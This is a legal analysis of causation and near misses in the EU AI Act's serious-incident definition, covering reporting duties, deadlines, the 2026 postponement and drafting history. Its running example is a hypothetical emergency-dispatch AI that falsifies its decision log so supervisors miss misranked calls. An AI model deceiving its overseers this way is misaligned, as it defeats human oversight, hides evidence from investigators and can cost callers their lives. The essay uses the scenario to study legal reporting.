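# Causation and near misses in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident

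## What does the AI Act require to be reported, by whom and from when?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts start to apply on different dates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. High-risk systems are legal but can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and most of the Act's duties concern them. Most AI systems pose little or no risk.

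A system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, it may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU product law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. Under Article 6(2) and Annex III, it may have one of the listed sensitive uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls.

A provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its own work. For example, a firm that writes CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sort job applications is a deployer. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident", as defined in Article 3(49), to the authorities. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes this duty first of all as an early warning system, which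 should help authorities spot harmful patterns and important risks.

### The definition

Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is a serious incident if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- Point (a) is "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". In the draft guidance the Commission counts as serious, for example, a condition that puts someone in hospital, or a temporary or permanent impairment of a body function.
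- Point (b) is "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Both adjectives must hold. The Commission would call a disruption irreversible if, for instance, someone had to rebuild the physical plant.
- Point (c) is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The word "serious" does not appear in it, though it does in the other three.
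- Point (d) is "serious harm to property or the environment". Damage to property should, in the Commission's view, come to more than 5% of the purchase price in any case.

Lawmakers did not change the wording of these listed harms when they amended the Act in July 2026, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The definition has three elements: an event (the incident or malfunctioning), a listed harm, and a causal link from the event to the harm. A near miss is an event that could have led to a listed harm but did not. The Act does not separately define "incident", and it imposes no general duty to report incidents that do not meet the definition of a serious incident.

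### Who reports, to whom and how fast

Article 73(1) requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where it occurred (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). This authority is the national body that polices products on the market. Not every country has one ready. After the July 2026 amendments, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) listed only eight Member States that had notified the Commission of a contact point for AI supervision, three of them provisionally.

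A provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Even if it has established neither, it must report within a fixed number of days after it (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident.

| Kind of serious incident | Latest report, counted from awareness | What makes the report due sooner |
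|---|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| Death of a person | 10 days | A causal link, or a suspicion of one |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | Awareness itself: the report is due immediately |

Suspicion is a lower threshold than reasonable likelihood, so a provider is less able to wait for its engineers' findings before reporting a death. Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement, roughly, as a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several Member States. The European Commission reads the two-day rule as covering such a breach only if it is also a serious incident.

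Even fifteen days may be too few to find out what a complicated system did, so Article 73(5) allows the provider to send an incomplete first report and complete it later. In the Commission's example, if nobody can tell after two days whether a disruption to infrastructure is irreversible, the provider should send an initial report anyway.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. One factor the Commission would consider is whether a change, such as an edit to the log files, makes it harder to reconstruct the sequence of events. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that enforce those rights. National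 authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

Deployers have a smaller role in reporting. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The Commission would consider a provider unreachable if it has not replied within 24 hours.

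Some providers have a narrower reporting duty under the AI Act, and others have none. For medical devices, providers must report only infringements under point (c), because device law has its own reporting rules. Article 73(9) sets the same limit for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. Article 73 does not apply to AI in cars, aircraft and the other products in Section B of Annex I. Machinery joined that group in July 2026, so the Commission's draft guidance is out of date where it names machinery as an example of a product covered by the duty.

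### Reports that go to the AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the versatile models on which other products build. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 75(1a), which requires providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office to send their serious incident reports to the Office instead of a national authority. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also highlights this change.

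Two groups of systems are involved. One consists of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another company in the same group. The other consists of systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The first group has exceptions, which leave these systems with national authorities:

- systems related to products under Annex I
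- critical infrastructure systems
- systems for the administration of justice
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

The time limits stay the same, but the information may go to a different country. A national report goes to the country where the incident happened, while the AI Office passes its information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The AI Office can also fine providers in this group for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, which would include failing to report.

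Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, have had a separate reporting duty since 2 August 2025. The National Law Review, a legal news site, lists this duty among the rules that the 2026 amendments did not delay.

### From when

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

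Whether Article 73 was postponed too is less clear than most summaries suggest, but on the plain text it was not, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. The only relevant provisions that the amended Article 113 postpones are Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Recital 40, which explains the delay, mentions the same three sections and repeats that the general date of application is 2 August 2026.

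However, the duty binds nobody before December 2027. It applies to "providers of high-risk AI systems", and no system is legally high-risk until then, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and is therefore among the postponed provisions.

Annex III has legal effect only through Article 6(2), which does not yet apply, so a recruitment tool is not high-risk today even if it matches the description in the annex. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act as a whole applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design from that date on. A tool on sale now would therefore fall outside Article 73 even if it were classed as high-risk.

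Recital 42 also fits this reading. It concerns machinery, for which the Commission must add equivalents of several AI Act provisions, including Article 73, to the separate machinery regulation. Lawmakers wanted these in place by 2 August 2028, in line with the high-risk rules and to avoid a legal gap. They evidently expected incident reporting and high-risk classification to start together.

The better reading is therefore that Article 73 already applies but has no practical effect yet, although no court appears to have ruled on this. For a provider, the result is much the same as a postponement. The deployer's duty in Article 26(5) is different because Article 26 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, which lawmakers did postpone.

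The exemption for older systems can cover new units for years after the start date. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

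### The standing of the draft guidance

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on the duty by 2 August 2025, but it did not publish even a draft until 26 September. It released a reporting form with the draft and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Lawyers at Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum noted after the July amendments that the Commission had still not published a final version, and none seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026.

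The draft is unfinished. Several lists of examples end in a bracketed ellipsis, and the sentence on when a provider should communicate with the bodies that certify products stops at the colon.

Even the final version of the guidance would not be legally binding. Article 73(7) asks the Commission for guidance to "facilitate compliance", and where lawmakers wanted it to make binding rules under the Act, they expressly empowered it to adopt delegated or implementing acts. A national authority may disagree with the guidance, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means. It would still be unwise to ignore the draft, because it is the most detailed official reading of Article 3(49). The Commission, which wrote the draft, will also receive the reports for systems the AI Office supervises, since the Act treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference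 to the Commission.

### An example: the emergency dispatch system

Suppose a company sells an ambulance service an AI system that ranks incoming emergency calls by urgency. The company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer. Ranking emergency calls is one of the uses in Annex III, so the system is high-risk. A supervisor at the ambulance service checks on the system by reading a log where the system is supposed to record how it ranked each call and why, but the system falsifies some entries.

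This is deceptive conduct, meaning behaviour that gives people a false picture of what an AI system is doing or has done. It may also be goal-directed conduct, meaning a series of actions in pursuit of an end that the system's provider or user did not set or approve. That depends on why the system falsified the log, and the example does not give the reason.

The assumptions here are that the high-risk rules already apply to the system, that it is not a medical device, and that the company has no equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. A further assumption is that the company built the system on another firm's general-purpose model, so any report would go to the national authority. If the company had used its own model, the report would go to the AI Office.

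The facts then come in four versions:

- **Version 1.** An audit finds the false entries. No call was delayed.
- **Version 2.** An ambulance came late. The caller recovered unaided.
- **Version 3.** An ambulance came late, and the caller died.
- **Version 4.** For months the system ranked calls from a mainly minority district low. Nobody has proved that any caller suffered an injury as a result.

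## What does "directly or indirectly leads to" demand?

In version 3 of the dispatch example, an ambulance came late and the caller died. Suppose the system had ranked the call too low and then logged a false reason for the ranking, so the supervisor who read the log saw nothing wrong. Death is a listed harm, and whether a false log entry counts as an "incident or malfunctioning" is a separate question. The remaining question is whether the system's behaviour "directly or indirectly" led to the death. The Act does not define "directly or indirectly leads to", and the caller's illness, the ranking, the false entry and the supervisor's inaction all played some part. The fullest official explanation of the phrase is in paragraphs 13 and 14 of the draft guidance.

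### The but-for test

In paragraph 13, the European Commission uses a version of the legal but-for test. An incident or malfunction caused a harm if that harm, "in its concrete form", would not have happened without it. To apply the test, a provider imagines the case without the incident or malfunction, with everything else unchanged, and asks whether the same harm would still have happened.

The Commission does not explain the phrase "in its concrete form". It most naturally means that the provider should consider the particular harm that occurred, including its time, manner and extent, rather than harm of the same general kind. Without a rule like this, nothing would count as causing a death, since everyone dies eventually. A faulty system that gives a terminally ill patient a fatal overdose in March causes that death, even though the illness would have killed the patient by summer.

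Read literally, though, the phrase covers too much. Anything that brings a death forward by half a minute changes its concrete form, so a system that delayed an ambulance by thirty seconds could count as a cause of a death that no ambulance could have prevented. The Commission sets no minimum difference, but a court would probably want one.

### Human decisions between the output and the harm

The causal link can also be indirect. The Commission explains this as "secondary effects" and gives four examples:

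- An AI system analyses a medical image wrongly, and a physician who relies on it makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
- A credit scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
- A system classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot.
- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the applications that passed.

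In each example the system only supplies information or sorts files, and a person or an organisation then acts on its output. Under the but-for test, a harm can have many causes. The physician's mistake is one of them, and the wrong image analysis is another, because the physician would not have made the mistake without it. This is true even though the physician has the training and the responsibility. Some legal systems treat a person's free and deliberate choice as breaking the chain between an earlier event and the harm, but the word "indirectly" makes that hard to argue where the person relied on the output as the provider intended.

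The link depends on that reliance. If the physician never opened the analysis, or had already settled on the diagnosis, the harm would have happened anyway, so the analysis did not cause it. The low-risk example expressly meets this requirement, since the doctor would easily have found the condition otherwise. The loan example is less complete because a refused loan is not itself a listed harm. The provider would have something to report only if the refusal also infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights.

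Medical device law has dealt with the same problem for longer. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of Member State representatives, publishes non-binding answers on incident reporting. According to its *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), indirect harm may result from a medical decision, an action or a failure to act based on information from a device. Its examples include misdiagnosis, delayed treatment and absence of treatment. The Commission drew on a later revision of this document for its list of serious harms to health. Al-Faruque (2024), in *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance to comply with MDR/IVDR*, reported that the November 2024 revision clarified how the concept of indirect harm applies to in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. These tests are a close parallel to most AI systems because they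 do harm mainly through what people decide after reading the result.

Under paragraph 14, the European Commission would count causation only where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, for instance in the instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

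The word "unexpected" must limit which user errors break the link. If every user error did, paragraph 14 would contradict the first example in paragraph 13, in which the physician plainly makes an error. A supervisor who trusts a log that looks normal is using the system as intended, and skimming the log after months without a problem is a mistake that any provider should foresee. If the ambulance service used the system to decide which patients to discharge from hospital, the link would probably fail under paragraph 14, unless the provider had reason to expect such use.

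Article 3(49) contains no such limit. A market surveillance authority could argue that the Commission has narrowed the law through guidance that cannot change it, and that an early warning system should detect harm from unexpected uses. The limit can be defended as fair and practical, because a provider designs and tests a system for certain uses and often knows little about the rest. That defence is stronger for liability than for reporting, since a report only informs the authority and does not make the provider pay for the harm. Paragraph 14 also concerns what users do, so it does not exclude harm that occurs because the system itself pursues a goal nobody set while the ambulance service uses it normally.

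### How a false log can cause a death

The false log entry in version 3 disabled a check that might have got the ambulance there sooner, but it did not slow the ambulance down. The entry may not seem like a cause, because it led only to something not happening, namely the supervisor's correction of the ranking.

In the similar case of the low-risk patient, the illness does the damage, and the AI system contributes by leading the doctor not to look further. The Commission treats this as indirect causation, and the MDCG expressly includes harm from a lack of action. By the same reasoning, a false entry is an indirect cause of the death if an honest one would have led the supervisor to correct the ranking in time.

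In high-risk systems the log is a safety feature, even if the ranking is the system's real output and the log only a record of it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that Article 12 requires these systems to support automatic recording of events, with enough detail to identify risky situations and reconstruct how the system functioned. A supervisor who relies on the log is therefore using it for one of its purposes.

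Whether the false entry caused this death depends on how the ambulance service uses the log. If the supervisor reads entries live, an accurate one could have saved the caller. If the supervisor reads them only at the end of each month, an accurate entry would have been read too late, so the false one did not cause this death, though it might cause a later one. Suppose accurate entries in January would have shown that the system ranks chest pain too low, and the provider would have fixed the fault in February. If a caller with chest pain dies in April because of the same fault, the false entries in January are part of the cause. Neither the Act nor the draft guidance limits the length of such a causal chain, although each added step makes the link harder to show.

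The false entry also hides evidence of its own effects, because investigators use logs to work out the order of events, and this log would record the ranking as sound. A similar problem could arise with general-purpose models. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), under the third draft of the Code of Practice, the voluntary code for providers of such models, signatories were to report the chain of events that "(directly or indirectly)" led to a serious incident, but only as far as they could reconstruct it. A provider that could not trace events past a falsified entry could give an incomplete account in good faith.

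### "Reasonably likely" or "more probable"?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the incident, so the answer to the but-for test is usually a probability. The European Commission allows for this in brackets in paragraph 13, where it is enough that, without the incident, the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred".

This wording is unclear. "Respectively" suggests that each of the two standards applies to a different situation, but the Commission does not identify the situations. The two standards could also be loose synonyms, though they lead to different results in version 3.

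Suppose that with an honest log the supervisor would catch 80% of misrankings in time, and that a prompt ambulance would save 60% of the callers who die after a delay like this one. If the two chances are independent, the probability that an honest log would have prevented the death is

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

A 48% chance is arguably "reasonably likely" but not "more probable" than not, which would take more than 50%. So the false entry led to the death under the first standard but not the second.

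Small changes in the estimates can also change the result. If the supervisor caught 85% of misrankings instead of 80%, the probability would be 0.51 and the false entry would meet both standards. Few providers could estimate a supervisor's success rate that precisely, let alone within the ten days that the Act allows after a death.

The result also depends on which event the provider treats as the incident. If it is the misranking, the calculation no longer involves the supervisor, because without the misranking the ambulance would have come promptly and the caller would have lived with probability 0.6. That satisfies either standard, so the provider would have to report the death whatever the status of the false entry. The choice of standard decides the outcome only when the deception is the system's only fault, such as when a delay began with a human call-taker's typing error that the supervisor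 would have noticed if the system had recorded the call honestly.

The phrase "in its concrete form" could change the figure again. Read literally, it makes a death a day later a different harm. If a prompt ambulance would have given half of the callers it could not save one more day of life, the probability that the actual death would not have occurred becomes 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.64.

The "more probable" standard has another weakness when the same fault recurs. If there are ten deaths like this one, each with a probability of 0.48 that an accurate log would have prevented it, none meets the standard when judged alone, and the provider reports nothing. Yet the expected number of preventable deaths is 4.8, and if the cases are independent, the probability that at least one was preventable is about 99.9%. With two deaths, it is 73%. An authority that wants early warning of harmful patterns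 needs reports well before the tenth death.

"Reasonably likely" is the better standard for deciding whether to report, mainly because Article 73(2) refers to the "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, while "more probable" appears nowhere in Article 73. Also, under Article 73(6) the provider investigates after it has reported, so it would be odd to make the report depend on a finding that only an investigation could produce.

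This reading can reasonably be disputed, because "likely" often means "more likely than not" in everyday English. On that view, both of the Commission's phrases set the same threshold of just over 50%. Neither the Act nor the draft attaches a number to either phrase. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, raised the problem in its *Consultation Response* (2025). It called the combination of "likely to be causal" and indirect causality confusing without quantitative criteria, and asked the Commission to clarify it.

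Device law has a lower threshold that the Commission could have borrowed. A manufacturer must report when a causal relationship is "reasonably possible", which the MDCG interprets to mean that the device cannot reasonably be excluded as a contributory cause. In complex situations the manufacturer should assume that the device may have contributed, and in case of doubt it must report. The false entry would easily meet this threshold. But Article 73 refers to a likelihood, which is more than a possibility, and it has no counterpart to Article 87(7) of the Medical Device Regulation, which creates the duty to report in case of doubt. The device rules therefore help to explain "indirectly" but should not settle how probable the link must be.

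### When a likely or suspected link makes the report due

Article 3(49) requires that an incident "leads to" a harm and doesn't mention likelihood. Likelihood is introduced in Article 73, which determines when the provider must report. The drafting is slightly circular because Article 73(2), in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to a causal link between the AI system and the "serious incident", which by definition already includes a causal link to a harm. Read literally, this means the provider would first have to know that the incident led to the harm and then ask whether the system was likely to be involved in the incident. If the incident is a malfunction of that system, its involvement is obvious.

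The Commission avoids this result in paragraph 13, where it cites Article 73(2) for the idea that an incident may be "likely to be causal" for the harm. The reasonable likelihood then concerns the link between the system's conduct and the harm, which is the link in doubt. This reading is more workable, and it means that a provider cannot delay a report until it has proof.

After a death, suspicion is enough under Article 73(4), and it needs some basis in fact but no estimate of probability. The 0.48 therefore has little practical importance in version 3. If a provider has found a false entry for a call that ended in death and knows that a supervisor relied on the log, it has grounds for suspicion whether the true figure is 30% or 70%.

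If the caller dies on 1 March and an auditor finds the false entry on 5 March, suspicion arises on 5 March and the provider must report immediately. Waiting until 20 March, when engineers confirm that an accurate log would probably have led to a correction, would be a breach. If the caller instead survives with permanent brain damage, suspicion is not enough. The report is due once the provider has established a reasonable likelihood of a link, which might be on 5 March or some days later, depending on what the audit shows.

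The outer limits of ten and fifteen days run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware of the serious incident". On 1 March the ambulance service knew that a caller had died after a delay, but not that the AI system might be involved. If awareness required an established causal link, the outer limit would be pointless, because the report would already be due immediately. But if awareness of the death alone were enough, providers would have to report every death that followed a call their system had ranked.

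A sensible middle course is to count from the day when someone knows both of the harm and of facts that point to the system. The MDCG takes a similar approach for devices, starting the count when the manufacturer becomes aware of a "potentially serious incident". Under the middle course, the ten days in version 3 run from 5 March. A successful deception also postpones the deadline, because neither the provider nor the ambulance service has a reason to suspect anything as long as the log shows nothing unusual.

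### Where the but-for test breaks down

The but-for test gives strange results when two causes are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the supervisor had gone home ill on the night of the death and nobody was reading the log. The caller would still have died if the entry had been honest, because nobody would have seen it, or if the supervisor had stayed, because the supervisor would have read the false entry. Under the test, neither the false entry nor the absence caused the failure to correct the ranking, although together they explain it completely.

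The phrase "in its concrete form" does not help, since the death would have been the same in every detail. Many legal systems make an exception here and treat each sufficient cause as a cause, but paragraph 13 does not. In this example the provider must still report because of the misranking, since without it there would have been nothing to correct. But if the falsification were the system's only fault, a strict application of the test would excuse the provider from reporting because of a coincidence in the staff rota. The device standard would not excuse the provider, since nobody could reasonably exclude the false entry as a contributory cause.

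Harm that builds up from many small contributions causes a similar difficulty. The system might delay 200 calls in one day by about half a minute each, so that crews fall further behind and a caller dies that evening after waiting forty minutes. If any one of the 200 errors had not happened, the caller would still have died, perhaps a few seconds later, so no single error passes the test in any meaningful sense.

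The answer changes if the provider treats the day's errors as one malfunction, which is the natural description when they all come from the same fault. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that directly or indirectly leads to harm. The European Commission quotes this definition in a footnote and wants to match the OECD's framework wherever possible. Article 3(49) does not mention a series, but nothing in it prevents a provider from treating a day-long fault as one malfunction. If each error were assessed separately, a fault could fall outside the definition simply because its harm was spread across many small errors.

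Contributions from different companies are harder to combine. Suppose three high-risk systems from three providers, one for ranking calls, one for routing ambulances and one for assigning hospital beds, each delay a patient's care by ten minutes, and the patient dies because the total delay exceeds fifteen minutes. If any one of the systems had worked correctly, the delay would still have been twenty minutes. Each provider can truthfully argue that its system made no difference, and under the strict test none of them has to report the death. Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system", in the singular, so it is difficult to treat the three errors as one incident. An authority could reach a better result by asking whether each error contributed to the harm, and "indirectly" is broad enough to allow that, although it would go beyond what the Commission has written.

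### How product liability law eases proof

EU law on compensation deals with uncertain causation more fully. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers software, requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. It also makes causation easier to prove in two ways.

A court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". Death after a delay is typical of a dispatch system that ranks urgent calls too low. It is less obviously typical of a system that falsifies its log, so the caller's family might need a second presumption. That presumption applies if the claimant shows that the link is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it, particularly because of technical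 or scientific complexity. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required, the court must presume that the product was defective.

Article 13(1) of the directive also prevents a third party's act or omission from reducing the manufacturer's liability when it helped cause the damage. The supervisor's failure to notice the misranking would therefore not reduce what the manufacturer owes the family, much as it does not break the causal link under Article 3(49).

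These presumptions do not carry over to Article 73. Courts use them to settle disputes between two parties, often years after the event, whereas a provider has no opponent and only days to decide whether to report. The provider also judges its own conduct, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders. Article 73 partly compensates for this by requiring less certainty.

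The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The family of a caller who died could therefore have a claim over a dispatch system first sold in January 2027, well before Article 73 applies to providers of such systems.

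## Does an event count if it could have caused harm but did not?

Near misses probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Article 3(49) requires a listed harm, and lawmakers dropped an earlier wording that also covered events that might have caused one. No court has ruled on the point, and one can reasonably argue the opposite, because reporting only after someone has died gives little early warning. The answer determines whether version 1 of the dispatch example, in which an audit finds false log entries but no delayed calls, is a serious incident. It also largely settles version 2, in which the ambulance came late and the caller recovered unaided.

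### What the words require

An incident is serious if it "leads to" one of four outcomes, each a harm that has occurred. The definition does not contain "could", "may" or "risk". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so lawmakers had a word for possible harm and did not use it here. Karathanasis (2024) concluded in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* that lawmakers seem to have defined a serious incident as a risk that has materialised, although the Act otherwise takes a risk-based approach. Recital 110 is broader because it includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects among the systemic risks of general-purpose models.

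The reporting rules treat a serious incident as an event that has happened. Under Article 73(1), the provider reports to the country where the incident "occurred", and the time limits run from the day the provider becomes aware of it. These rules don't fit a reading of the present tense "leads to" as describing a tendency, as in "smoking leads to cancer", because a tendency has no place or date. On that reading, a fault that tends to kill people would be a serious incident even before anyone died.

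The "reasonable likelihood" in Article 73(2), as printed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, concerns only the causal link, so the harm itself must already have happened. Two things therefore have to be true: someone suffered a listed harm, and the system caused it. The probability that both are true is

P(harm) × P(the system caused it, given the harm).

In version 3 the caller is dead, so the first factor is 1 and only the second is in doubt. The second factor was 0.48 under the assumptions used earlier for the false log entry. In version 1 the provider may know exactly what the system did wrong, but the first factor is 0, so the product is also 0. The lower threshold of suspicion in Article 73(4) does not change this result, because it applies only "in the event of the death of a person".

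### How "might have led" disappeared from the definition

The first draft of the Act, the European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), had a broader definition. Article 3(44) covered any incident that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to a listed harm. "Might have led" describes a past near miss, and "might lead" describes an event that could still cause harm. Version 1 would have met both descriptions if the false entries had hidden dangerous rankings and the ambulance service was still using the system.

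The Council of the European Union, where the governments of the Member States negotiate laws, then redrafted the definition. Slovenia, which chaired the talks in late 2021, circulated a partial compromise, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which added malfunctions to the definition and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations to the list of harms. By 25 November 2022, the references to possible harm were gone. The text prepared for ministers under the Czech presidency, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm.

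The European Parliament wanted to keep the broader version. Amendment 199 in its position of 14 June 2023, published on EUR-Lex, contains the words "leads, might have led or might lead". Parliament also wanted to count any "serious" disruption of critical infrastructure, even if it was not "irreversible".

Negotiators settled on the Council's wording. *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), from the law firm Schoenherr, reproduces the negotiated text and labels the origin of most lines. It labels the line containing "leads to" as "Council Mandate". The definition of a widespread infringement, which includes acts "likely to harm" people's collective interests, is labelled "EP Mandate", meaning Parliament's position. The negotiators thus left possible harm out of the definition of a serious incident, even though they accepted likely harm in another definition in the same article.

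The Council's reason for the change is less clear. Its two cover notes list the main amendments, but neither gives a reason for this one. One guess is that the Council wanted to reduce the burden of reporting, since the 2022 note describes changes to other rules on high-risk systems as making them "less burdensome". Another guess is that "might lead" would have covered a very large number of events once the list of harms included breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because almost any error in a recruitment tool might lead to discrimination.

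Even without a stated reason, this drafting history supports excluding near misses in two ways. First, it settles what "leads" means. The 2021 draft also included "might have led or might lead", which would have been superfluous if "leads" already covered possible harm. The Council deleted those words and kept "leads". Second, it shows that the "reasonable likelihood" in Article 73 was never meant to cover near misses. The 2021 proposal already used that phrase in its reporting article, then Article 62, to deal with doubt about the cause, while the broader definition covered harm that had not occurred. Only the "reasonable likelihood" wording is still in the Act.

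The Court of Justice uses drafting history cautiously when interpreting legislation. In *Antonissen* (1991), a case about how long jobseekers may stay in another Member State, it gave no legal significance to a declaration in the Council's minutes because the legislation did not reflect it. The history of Article 3(49) is stronger evidence because the change is visible in the legal text.

### How other EU laws cover possible harm

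The 2021 wording came almost exactly from EU medical device law. Article 2(65) of the Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. If an infusion pump starts to deliver ten times the right dose and a nurse stops it in time, the manufacturer must report the event.

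NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, distinguishes between two kinds of event that would both be near misses in the AI Act's terms. The first is a near miss as Article 6(5) of NIS2 defines it, an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not materialise. If a hospital's filter blocks a phishing email, for example, the hospital may report it voluntarily under Article 30. The second is an actual incident that could have caused severe disruption but did not. If attackers get into the hospital's network, Article 23(3) requires the hospital to report the incident if it "has caused or is capable of causing" such disruption, even if the hospital removes the attackers before they disrupt any services.

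The Critical Entities Resilience Directive goes further by requiring operators of essential services, such as power and water, to report incidents that significantly disrupt their services or "have the potential" to do so.

In aviation, a serious incident is by definition a near miss. The *Definition of a serious incident* from the Swiss accident investigation board (SUST) requires circumstances that indicate "a high probability of an accident". Its examples include fuel shortages, two aircraft coming too close to each other, and fires on board, even if the crew puts them out. The term "serious incident" therefore has no fixed meaning that could settle whether near misses count for AI.

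| Provision | Wording | Consequence if no harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 2(65) | "led, might have led or might lead" | The manufacturer must report |
| NIS2, Article 23(3) | "has caused or is capable of causing" | The operator must report an actual breach that could have caused severe disruption |
| NIS2, Articles 6(5) and 30 | An event that could have compromised data or services | The operator may report |
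| Critical Entities Resilience Directive, Article 15 | "have the potential to significantly disrupt" | The operator must report |
| AI Act, Article 3(61) | "has harmed or is likely to harm" | The act can still be a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | "leads to" | No report, on the plain wording |

Lawmakers who wanted to include possible harm could therefore have used one of several phrases already found in other laws. This argument is limited because each law has its own aims and drafters. The European Commission also notes in its draft guidance that definitions from other sectors do not apply to the AI Act, and that those laws generally define incidents by their "actual or potential negative consequences". A near miss may well be an "incident" in that broad sense, but it would not be a serious one, because the AI Act's definition also requires that the incident "leads to"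 harm.

Comparisons within the AI Act are more persuasive. Besides Article 3(61), there is the ban on manipulative AI in Article 5, which applies where a practice causes harm or is "reasonably likely to cause" it. In its 2022 text, the Council kept that phrase in the bans but left likely harm out of the definition of a serious incident.

Article 73(3) is better read as creating no separate duty to report widespread infringements. It sets a two-day limit for "a widespread infringement or a serious incident" affecting critical infrastructure, but the limit applies only to "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 concerns serious incidents alone. A separate duty would provide a way around the exclusion, because Article 3(61) defines widespread infringements to include unlawful conduct that is merely likely to harm people in several countries. The Commission also reads the rule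 narrowly, although it writes in paragraph 4 of the draft guidance that the reporting duty applies to serious incidents "and widespread infringements".

The clearest sign that the Commission does not count near misses is its treatment of NIS2. In paragraph 17 of the draft guidance, it quotes the NIS2 test in full, including "capable of causing". But when it explains which of these incidents also count under the AI Act, it mentions only those reported for "having caused severe operational disruption", and the disruption must also be irreversible and caused by an AI system. Paragraph 18 repeats "having caused" for incidents that another company reports. The Commission is unlikely to have left out "capable of causing" by accident, since it had just quoted it. The OECD, whose framework the Commission wants to match, likewise calls an event that is only potentially harmful an AI hazard rather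 than an AI incident.

In practice, the gap in reporting near misses is smaller for infrastructure than for other uses. If an AI system nearly causes a regional blackout, the grid operator may have to report it under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, even though the AI provider has no duty to do so under Article 73. No similar rule covers a recruitment tool or, under the assumptions of the dispatch example, the company that ranks emergency calls.

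### Can the purpose of the duty bring near misses back in?

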